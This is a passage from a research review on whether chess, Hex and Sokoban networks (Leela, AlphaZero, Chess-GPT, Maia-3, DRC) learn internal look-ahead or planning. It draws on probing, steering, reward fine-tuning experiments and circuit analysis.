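| None | Adaptive | 94.1% | 60.5% | 79.2% | +10 |
| None | Fixed | 94.0% | 60.8% | 80.7% | −1 |
| Entropy bonus | Adaptive | 94.9% | 62.3% | 81.6% | −6 |
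| Entropy bonus | Fixed | 94.0% | 60.5% | 79.2% | +7 |
| Reverse KL | Adaptive | 94.8% | 62.7% | 81.3% | +16 |
| Reverse KL | Fixed | 94.8% | 62.5% | 81.0% | +10 |
| Forward KL | Adaptive | 94.9% | 62.7% | 81.4% | +12 |
| Forward KL | Fixed | 94.7% | 62.2% | 81.1% | +17 |

The gains in playing strength are small. A 17-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 52%, and the forward-KL network with a fixed temperature scored the same in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues ran each version only once and picked the best setting of each penalty, so some of the improvement may be luck.

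The mates are more relevant to look-ahead. The original network already solved nearly all mates in one or two, so the gains were concentrated in mates of three moves or more. In the steering experiment on T82, adding a single vector improved puzzle scores by nearly 4 percentage points without any training to calculate further. The gains in BT4 could likewise come from giving more weight to an answer the network already had, rather than from reward extending its look-ahead.

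Puzzle scores are also a poor measure of playing strength. As a control, the researchers trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, more than any version trained on self-play, but its rating fell by 258 points.

From the starting position, it took about 22,000 different four-move sequences to cover 95% of the original network's probability. After training without a regulariser to keep the network close to its earlier play, a single sequence accounted for 99.9%. New games always began from the starting position, so the network learned from an ever narrower range of openings.

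The probabilities the network gave to complete solutions of hard puzzles also became more extreme, close to 1 for some and close to 0 for others. Their average rose from 0.30 to 0.60, while their geometric mean, which drops sharply if even a few values are near zero, fell from 0.20 to 0.01.

### Moves the network had almost ruled out

The clearest finding is about which mistakes the training corrected. Across 100,000 puzzles, the original BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. Miłosz and colleagues sorted these positions by the probability BT4 had given the right move, then checked how many the two KL-penalised versions with an adaptive temperature got right.

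| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.30 | 2,208 | About 41% |

Rank mattered in the same way. Training corrected 29% of the errors when the right move had been the network's second choice and 11% when it had been the third. None of the 186 solutions ranked sixth or lower became the first choice. Miłosz and colleagues describe the effect as promoting near misses.

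They give the same explanation as in the policy-gradient example, that reward hardly reinforces a move the network rarely plays. The adaptive temperature makes unlikely moves even rarer. Suppose the network gives its first choice a probability of 0.50 and the winning move 0.05. At temperature 1, it plays the winning move one-tenth as often as its first choice. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio, so it plays the winning move one-hundredth as often.

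The network was very unlikely to meet these exact puzzles in self-play, so it had to learn from similar positions. If it hardly ever tried the right kind of move in those positions, it had little chance to learn that such moves work. A tree search is more likely to find them. In the rerun by Sandmann and colleagues, the search strongly favoured solutions that T82 had underrated.

Poor exploration may explain the zero in the first row, but so may the short training run. The network could make large changes, since the solutions it recovered gained 36 to 42 percentage points on average. But raising a solution's probability from 0.30 to 0.66 multiplies its odds by about 4.5, while a move at 0.04 would have to gain a factor of 12.5 on a rival at 0.50 to draw level. A longer run might have achieved this.

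The two versions in the table were also trained with a KL penalty for departing from the original network. The reverse-KL penalty directly discourages raising the probability of a move that the original network rated as unlikely. Miłosz and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the versions without a regulariser, so the result doesn't establish a 5% limit for reward training in general.

### How much of this was reward?

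The experiment supplied very little reward in the strict sense. It ran for 2,000 steps, or about 2 million moves. If a game lasts roughly 200 moves, that is about 10,000 finished games, and only one update in 200 used a real result. The others used the value network's predictions.

BT4's value network, also trained on search games, often evaluated moves more accurately than its policy network. Miłosz and colleagues examined six corrected puzzles in detail. In five of them, the original value network rated the position after the winning move well above the position after the move BT4 chose. In one, it gave a queen sacrifice a predicted score of 100%, while the policy network ranked the sacrifice third. T82's networks also disagree. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its value network rates the position after the solution higher than the position after the policy network's move.

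In such cases, self-play mainly transfers information from one part of the network to another. The policy network tries a move, the rules produce the next position, and a value network trained on search games rates the move. An agent that started with random weights would instead have to learn from wins and losses which positions are good, and its evaluations would be close to useless for a long time.

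The training also had limited power to build anything new. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest Chessformer on about 15 billion positions, some 7,000 times as many as this experiment used. Most of BT4's layers had a very low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The rate was about three times higher for the last layer and the policy output, because Lin and colleagues had found that the last layer determines the details of individual moves. That arrangement favours changes near the output, where T82 discards correct answers. BT4 therefore seems more likely to have learned to weigh its existing candidates differently than to have acquired a new way of finding them.

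Nobody has checked whether training made the network's look-ahead stronger or weaker, or left it the same while changing the output. Miłosz and colleagues compared the network's moves, probabilities and playing strength before and after training, but they did not probe or patch its activations.

Running the look-ahead tests on both versions of the network could answer this question with fairly little compute. The most informative version would be one trained with no regulariser, for much longer and from a wider range of openings. If that version's look-ahead grew stronger, that would suggest reward can favour look-ahead once a network has it. If it weakened while the network kept winning, that would suggest T82 and BT4 look ahead partly because they were trained to imitate a search.

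## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero and in networks with other teachers

The look-ahead tests described so far covered only chess networks that learned from tree search. Researchers have looked for human chess concepts in a wider range, including some networks that learned from human games, so the results for concepts can be compared across teachers. A *concept* in this literature is a property of a position that players have a name for, such as a lead in material (the total value of a player's pieces) or a threat of checkmate.

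### Probing AlphaZero as it trains

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network learned to represent many human chess concepts, although it trained without human games and nothing in its training encouraged it to represent the board as humans do. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took many of the concepts from the hand-written terms that Stockfish 8 adds up to evaluate a position. They wrote short programs to detect others, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move.

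For each concept they trained a probe that predicts its value c from the activations z_i in one layer, using the weighted sum b + Σ_i w_i z_i. Training chooses the weights that minimise

average of (c − b − Σ_i w_i z_i)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|.

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe *sparse*. A weighted sum of a few activations cannot generate moves and check them for mate, so if such a probe detects a threat of mate, the network has probably already done most of the computation.

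The researchers trained separate probes for successive layers and for copies of the network saved at different points in training. The earliest copy, which has random weights, is the baseline.

Many concepts became easy for the probes to read as training went on. But after about 100,000 training steps, the probes read material less accurately from the late layers than they had before. Perhaps the late layers keep only what the network needs to choose a move and predict the result.

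Many of the concepts became readable around the time AlphaZero's opening play was changing fast, which the researchers take as a sign of a critical period in its learning. Kramnik compared games from successive stages and found that AlphaZero first got clearly better at judging material, then at king safety, and only later at judging which attacks would succeed.

This method may find only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. The group therefore also split the activations into additive components without naming any concept in advance, and several had a meaning that a chess player would recognise.

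### Which concepts need consequences

AlphaZero's network can represent material without predicting anything, because it only has to add up the pieces on the board it receives. A concept is relevant to environment models only if working it out requires considering a future position.

| Concept | How a program would establish it | Positions needed besides the current one |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Add up the values of the pieces | None |
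| Check | Follow the lines of attack to the king | None |
| Pin (a piece shields a more valuable one behind it) | Follow the line of attack past the piece | None |
| A move that would fork two pieces | Make the move and list what the piece now attacks | One |
| Threat of mate in one | Try each of the opponent's moves, then each reply | Up to about 930, with 30 moves a side |

The names of these concepts can be misleading. For example, Stockfish's "threats" score mostly counts attacks that already exist on the board, so a network that represents it accurately may not represent anything about the future.

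A probe that detects a threat of mate is better evidence, but it is still not conclusive, because a network can often recognize the threat from a familiar pattern. If a king stands on its back row behind three unmoved pawns and an enemy rook has an open column, there is usually a threat of mate, and a network could learn this without working out any later position. A stronger test would use pairs of positions that differ only in a detail that determines whether the threat exists, such as one escape square. Jenner and colleagues built their altered positions on a similar principle.

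When the researchers used probes to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations, some of the largest errors came in positions where one side could capture the other's queen. Stockfish's formula counts that queen as if it were safe, because its search handles captures. AlphaZero's activations seemed to reflect the coming loss, but that loss is only one move away, and a network could predict it from the attack alone.

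### Whether the search finds a concept before the network does

If concepts pass from the search into the network, they should appear in the search first. The most direct test of this uses the connection game Hex. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board. Its network has 8 layers of 512 units, and its search examines 64 nodes per move. Playing as black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, an established Hex program.

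They chose nine concepts from the Hex literature. One is the *bridge*, in which two stones of the same colour have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Some concepts are negative, such as the *dead cell*, an empty cell that can't affect the result no matter who fills it.

For each concept they built two kinds of test:

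- A probe tried to tell boards with the concept from boards without it. As a control, the researchers moved every cell to a fixed random place, which keeps all the information but makes the boards meaningless as Hex, and trained the probe again. They counted only the accuracy above this control.
- A *behavioural test* put the agent in a position where it would win if it used the concept correctly and lose otherwise. For a bridge, the opponent has just filled one of the two cells and the agent must fill the other. For negative concepts, the test was whether the agent avoided pointless cells as it played on.

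The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. The search passed them before the policy network did, and probe accuracy improved later still. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first, and that the network learns them as it is trained to match the search's output. By the end of training the measures had largely converged.

The comparison between the search and the policy network is the stronger half of this evidence, since both were scored on the same tests. Probe accuracy is on a different scale, so it is unclear what it would mean for the two curves to rise "together". The ladder concepts, which concern chains of forced moves along an edge, were an exception in that probes detected them easily, possibly because they can take fewer forms.

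The network also seems to have had part of the answer before the agent could use it. A looser measure of success, whether the right move scored more than one standard deviation above the average move, rose earliest. Lovering and colleagues call this "pre-conceptual" information. The search relies on the network's predictions, so a discovery by the search may depend on something the network has partly learned. The network also learns from the search, and the order of events measured at 20 checkpoints can't fully separate the two influences.

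Even a perfectly clear order would leave the main question open. A search with the rules of Hex can find the saving move at a bridge by trying it, so it will tend to pass these tests before a network that has to answer in one pass. This would be true whether the network later acquired the concept by copying the search or because the concept wins games. Distinguishing these two explanations would again take a matching network trained without search. The Hex study does rule out, at least for these concepts, the possibility that the network learned everything from wins and losses while the search only added some accuracy.

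The network's architecture does not indicate which cells of the board are neighbours. By the 15th of the 20 checkpoints, however, the cells that its first layer represented most similarly were almost exactly the true neighbours. The network had therefore learned the geometry of the board, much of it presumably from search targets that depend on that geometry. This representation began to improve only after the agent had started to pass behavioural tests, so it was not a prerequisite for everything else the agent learned.

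The other result is a failure, because at the end of training the agent still made moves that could not affect the game in about 25% of the relevant tests. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward winning quickly, so once every move wins, the search barely distinguishes between them. In one game the agent gave a higher probability to a move that prolonged the game than to one that won immediately, and the search valued both above 0.98. The network learned no more about pointless moves than its training targets required. The reward doesn't depend on speed either, so an agent trained on reward alone would probably show the same weakness.

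Hex is limited as evidence about environment models because a move only adds one stone, which makes the next position trivial to predict. All the difficulty lies in seeing who can force a connection. The Hex findings therefore concern consequences several moves away and provide almost no evidence about whether a network has learned how moves change a board.

### New concepts found with the help of search lines

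In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search to find concepts that humans lack, whereas McGrath's group had looked for ones that humans already have.

They started from positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. They ran the network on the positions along both lines and recorded its activations, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the rejected one. A concept is then a direction v in the space of activations that satisfies

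v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t,

with Σ_i |v_i| as small as possible. In words, v measures something that the positions in the better plan have more of, all the way along.

The researchers then filtered the concepts in two ways. First, to test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version's choices improved in new positions of the same kind. Second, they judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

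They then tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the second set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had about a dozen puzzles per round and there was no control group, so some of the gain could be due to practice or luck. The result is still good evidence that at least some of the directions correspond to something a strong player can use.

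This is an impressive method for learning from a machine, but it is weak evidence of an internal environment model. The search program used the rules to produce every later position, and the network only responded to the positions it was given. Its activations distinguish good plans from bad ones after the search program has played them out. To show look-ahead, the activations would have to contain the same information when the network sees only the starting position. Jenner and colleagues tested this in Leela.

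### A network that never sees the board

Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT, a language model, only to predict the next character in written records of human games (*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*). The model had no rules, board, reward or search. Linear probes could still read the current position from its activations, and when Karvonen edited this internal board by changing the activations, the model's play changed accordingly.

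AlphaZero and Leela are given the position, but Chess-GPT's input contains only moves, so it can represent where the pieces are only by working it out from those moves. Standard notation makes this harder. "Nf3" means that a knight moved to f3 but usually leaves out where it came from, so clearing the right square requires information about where the knights were and how knights move. The sorting of concepts by whether they need consequences therefore depends on the input. A piece's location belongs in the top row of the table for AlphaZero, but for Chess-GPT it is the result of every move so far.

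Chess-GPT is better evidence of an environment model than most of the concepts in AlphaZero, because it has to work out the positions that result from moves. But the players have already made those moves. Keeping track of a game is not planning, and a network could do it without ever applying the same knowledge to candidate moves.

Karvonen was following up an experiment by Li and colleagues on Othello, a game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's pieces. Li's group trained a similar network on randomly generated games, in which moves were chosen without looking ahead or trying to win, and found that it also represented the board. Because a single move in Othello can change many squares, the network had to learn a good deal about the effects of moves. So a network trained to predict a sequence of moves can learn to keep track of a changing board without a skilled teacher.

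Neither network learned from reward, however. Both were trained on a prediction task that almost directly requires a representation of the board, because they could not identify legal moves without one. These results show that the right prediction task produces a representation of the state, but not whether training to win would do so.

Chess-GPT also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict their next move. Karvonen found this estimate in the network's activations. Adding a vector that represents high skill raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times. Without this vector, the network played below its ability because it was imitating players of the skill it had estimated.

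### Leela's architecture with human teachers

Maia-3, a family of networks that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves, is a closer comparison with Leela. It uses the same Chessformer architecture as their strongest Leela network. It was trained on *blitz* games from Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicts 57.1% of human moves. Better predictors now exist, but the Maia-3 networks are the ones whose internals researchers have studied.

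Monroe and colleagues broke Maia-3's activations down into 8,192 features and examined the positions and squares where each was most active. Many features matched tactical ideas such as forks and pins, and were most active on the squares involved. As with Lin's features in BT4, nobody had specified these ideas in advance. A pin exists on the current board, and so does a fork if the forking piece has already arrived. The examples don't show how many of the features concern forks that are still to come.

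The network takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can ask it for the move of a beginner or of an expert without changing any of its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to find out where in the network the work happens at each level of skill. He studied the version with 23 million parameters, which has 8 layers of 16 attention heads. He removed each head in turn and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. If m_l is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation is

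Σ_l l · m_l / Σ_l m_l.

Litman calls this the causal centre of mass. He measured it for moves that attack the king and queen at once (forks), raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 in steps of 100. The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four types of piece. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Depending on the piece, 47% to 69% of the shift came between 700 and 1,100, which are beginners' ratings.

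Quiet moves also came to depend on deeper layers, and so did blunders, even though the network became less and less likely to play them. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that depth merely follows the network's confidence in a move. A second measure, how late in the network a fork's score passed 75% of its final value, gave similar results.

For knight forks, Litman traced much of the change to individual heads. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, grew four to eight times stronger and accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2,500. The head in layer 5 tends to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight would attack both it and another piece. This information about a position one move away belongs in the fourth row of the table.

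Litman points out that the direction matches van Opheusden and colleagues' 2023 finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But Litman's own puzzle data give little support to the conclusion that Maia-3 looks further ahead when it imitates stronger players. For each kind of puzzle, he subtracted the shift for the network's best other move from the shift for the solution.

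| Kind of puzzle | Extra shift for the solution, in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |
| Mate by a knight against a hemmed-in king | 0.30 |
| Any fork | 0.20 |
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
| Long solution without mate | 0.10 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

Longer mates don't shift more than short ones, although one would expect them to if deeper layers were doing more look-ahead at higher ratings. Sacrifices, which gave the clearest signs of look-ahead in Leela, show no extra shift either. The shift does seem to depend on which pieces are involved.

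This is not evidence that Maia-3 lacks look-ahead. In Leela, much of the effect ran through one head out of 360, and an average over all heads could easily miss a similar head in Maia-3. Litman also measured only how much each head matters to the current move and did not probe for later moves. Layers and moves are different units, so a shift of less than one layer can't be converted into a number of moves.

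### Concepts under every teacher

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined the 270-million-parameter transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. AlphaZero's late layers similarly represented material less accurately than its earlier ones.

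| Network | What it learned to predict | Did its teacher look ahead? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Search results and game results | Yes | Many human concepts, including threats of mate |
| Hex agent | Search results and game results | Yes | Bridges and other connection patterns |
| 270M transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | Yes | Control of the centre, well-placed knights |
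| Maia-3 | Human moves | Yes, as far as people do | Forks and pins |
| Chess-GPT | The text of human games | Yes, as far as people do | The board and the players' skill |
| Li's Othello network | Random legal moves | No | The board |

The spread of teachers weakens the case for crediting AlphaZero's concepts to any one feature of its training. Write C for the discovery of some concept in AlphaZero. How far C favours the copying reading over the performance reading depends on the ratio

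P(C | copied from search) / P(C | selected by performance).

If networks form the concept under almost any teacher, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. Finding the concept then doesn't help distinguish the readings. It also doesn't show what reward can do, since Maia-3 and Chess-GPT acquired chess concepts with no reward for winning. Networks most likely learn material, pins and control of the centre because these are useful summaries of a chess position for nearly any purpose.

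The table doesn't support extending this to concepts that depend on consequences. Its only teacher that didn't look ahead is the random one, and the network trained on random moves supplied evidence only about the board. Using human moves doesn't remove the confound. A player usually forks the king and queen because they can capture the queen next move, so a network that predicts the fork is learning from the result of a calculation, as Leela's does. The player's calculation is also look-ahead, though it is shallower and less reliable than a tree search.

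How much players calculate also depends on how much time they have. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 without the moves made after a player first fell below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network the same size as Maia-3 that also receives information about time. Its accuracy at predicting moves was 1.3 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall, and 4.9 points higher when time was critically short. Shuffling the time information removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. People evidently choose differently when they are short of time, although caution or panic could explain some of the difference, as well as shallower calculation.

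Human players vary widely in how far they look ahead, so training on their games allows a comparison that is difficult with search targets. The original Maia was a set of separate networks, each trained on players in a narrow range of ratings. Researchers could likewise train some Chessformers on games by weak players and others on the same number of games by strong players, then run the tests for third and fifth moves on each network. If a network's look-ahead tracked that of the players it learned from, that would support the copying reading. If networks trained on weak players looked ahead just as far as those trained on strong players, the teacher's look-ahead would matter less than the copying reading implies. The tests would need care, since a network that imitates weak players will fail most of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, but Sandmann's group has shown that the tests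 can work on puzzles a network gets wrong.

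## Agents trained on reward with no search teacher

The best evidence that an agent can learn to plan from reward alone comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. Guez and colleagues introduced the agent, called DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, and researchers have since studied the internals of several versions. No search algorithm supplied its training targets or helped choose its moves, either during training or afterwards. It therefore avoids the confound that affects Leela, though it has others.

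### The puzzle and the reward

The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 × 8 squares with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull one. A box moves only if the square on its far side is free. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so one push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for completing the level. It also loses 0.01 points per step, or 0.1 in the version that Taufeeque's group trained. An episode ends after about 120 steps.

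This reward can encourage short-sighted moves. Suppose one target lies in the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box into the entrance earns a point at once but blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues discounted later rewards by 3% per step, so the 10 points for completing the level after 40 steps are worth 10 × 0.97⁴⁰, or about 3 points, at the start. That is still more than the immediate point, but the reward doesn't show the agent which moves complete the level.

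The agent learns by an *actor-critic* method, a policy gradient with a second output (the critic) that predicts how much reward is still to come. After each action a, training moves the network's weights in the direction

(g − v) · ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. The critic's prediction is v, and g is an estimate of the discounted reward that followed, so the sign of g − v determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. Training applies the rules of Sokoban only when the agent acts, and no program tries out moves in advance.

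### A network shaped like the board

DRC stands for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM is a memory module laid out as a grid, with a set of numbers for every square of the board. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its immediate neighbours. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs through them three times before every action. Each run is called a *tick*. The memory carries over from one action to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began several actions earlier. DRC(3,3) has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly 1% of T82's.

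Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks trained on reward, including three whose structure imitates a planning algorithm.

| Network | Planning structure built in | New levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
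| I2A | Simulation with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM with no grid | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The agent also behaved as a planner might. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board did not change during these *thinking steps*, so the improvement could only have come from the extra computation. An LSTM with no grid did not improve with thinking steps.

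Bush and colleagues point out that complex rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. They therefore looked for the plans themselves.

### Reading the plan from each square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about individual squares, and they probed for two of them:

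- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode had ended. The smallest probes received the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and larger ones received the numbers for a 3 × 3 block of squares. The baseline probes received the contents of the same board squares instead of the network's activations.

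The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. In most levels the agent never visits most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Averaging the published scores for the five labels gives each direction as much weight as "never".

| Fact | Squares the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
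|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The nine-square baseline is fairer, and probes on the network's activations still score almost twice as high. Reading more squares improves the baseline much more than the activation probes, so the network seems to store each part of its plan in the activations at the square it concerns. An untrained DRC network might have been an even harder baseline to beat, since it also spreads information across the board.

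The researchers also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than their baseline, so the plan resembles a map marked with arrows more than a list of moves.

In a replica of the agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. In Leela, by comparison, the evidence of look-ahead fades at about the seventh move.

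### One level, step by step

Bush and colleagues designed levels with the corridor described above. In one of them, the corridor is 14 squares long. The agent starts directly below a box, and the entrance square, with its target, is directly above the box. They made the agent wait five steps, which gave it 15 ticks, and read the agent approach direction at the end of each step.

1. After the first step, the arrows lead straight up into the box. Following them would earn a point and make the level unsolvable.
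2. Over the next steps, a chain of arrows grows backwards from the box at the far end of the corridor towards the entrance.
3. Once the chain reaches the entrance, the first part of the plan changes. The arrows now take the agent to the left side of the nearby box, so that it will push the box to the right, out of the way, and walk into the corridor.

The agent solved this level after the wait and failed it without one.

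To check that the result didn't depend on a single level, the researchers made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2 without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to do the same at length 10, and three at length 14. Each extra step let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor, as expected if the plan spreads across the board at a roughly constant speed. A rule of thumb such as "never block a corridor" would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

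### Signs of search and evaluation

In other levels, arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, often for several boxes in the same tick. Bush and colleagues liken this to *parallel bidirectional search*. Searching from both ends is efficient because each half of the route is short, and it suits Sokoban unusually well because the board shows both ends. Monte Carlo tree search starts only from the current position. The agent's procedure fits its task, as one would expect if training on reward had produced it.

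The plans also change in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, even though one of them can reach only that target. By the fifth tick, the other box has a route to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the arrows changed to go around it in all five of their published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five. A planner that re-examined its options at every step would have found the other two shortcuts. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop improving them.

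The researchers chose these examples from levels they had made by hand, and they describe this evidence as qualitative. The corridor results are stronger evidence because they cover a whole set of levels and the prediction could easily have been wrong.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses its plan by changing the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the long route's initial direction at the start of that route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from random probes.

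| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the longer route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the longer route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers also improved the agent's play. They took 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked when it had no time to think, and added an arrow for stepping into the entrance, as if the chain had already reached that point. The agent then solved levels it had otherwise failed. Merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to do that. Jenner's group had no such result for Leela.

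Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on difficult standard levels, choosing squares at random. Changing the planned direction of a box altered what the agent did in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, excluding directions that would obviously trap the box. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser standard.

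That last result seems to conflict with the first row of the table. Taufeeque and colleagues later offered the explanation that the agent's planned path affects its actions only while it isn't pushing a box. In the levels with two walking routes, the agent walks a long way before it reaches any boxes. In ordinary levels, the box plan probably determines most of what it does.

### When the plans appear in training

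Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Both measures rose together early in training. This correlation is only moderate evidence that one depends on the other, since many things improve early in training. But Bush and colleagues also found that thinking steps began to make the plans more accurate at about the same time as they began to make the agent more successful.

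Stronger evidence that reward favoured planning comes from an odd habit. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it does this to gain time to plan, and they tested the idea in several ways:

- Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.
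- The probe's F1 score for the plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other episodes.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They trained new agents that could choose to wait at a lower cost than moving. These agents waited more, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

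Not every circle improves the plan, and some are probably accidents. But the agent still circled after training, even though circling loses points directly and helps only by improving later decisions. So the pressure to plan in this agent came from the reward itself.

### The circuits behind the plan

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how the network builds its plans. Its three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each holding one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these carry the plan and called them *path channels*. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

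They tested this classification by erasing the information the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

The weights between these channels build a plan in five stages:

1. **Start.** Weights that read the board activate a few path-channel squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
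2. **Extend.** Other weights copy the activation to the next square. In a "right" channel, they carry it rightwards from a box and leftwards from a target. Separate, weaker weights pass it to a channel for another direction, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight on.
3. **Stop.** Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which keep the route from running through or past them.
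4. **Prune.** If a route runs into an obstacle, the same weights carry the negative numbers back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
5. **Choose.** Where two short-term routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The second stage contains part of an environment model. Its weights encode that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right, and the third stage encodes that the box can't enter a wall. The researchers claim to have found only some components of such a model, and nothing in these circuits predicts a complete future board.

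The researchers also used this account to predict how a change would affect the network. The original network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. In the earlier paper, a version adapted to larger boards had failed on zigzag mazes of 16 × 16 squares or more, however much time it had to compute. If long routes fade before they are complete, stronger extension weights should help. When the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same kinds of circuit in four other networks they had trained separately.

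### Does the agent search?

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper, with low confidence, that the agent does not search internally. They found no representation of a plan's value and no sign of several plans at once. The levels that needed more thinking time also weren't the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

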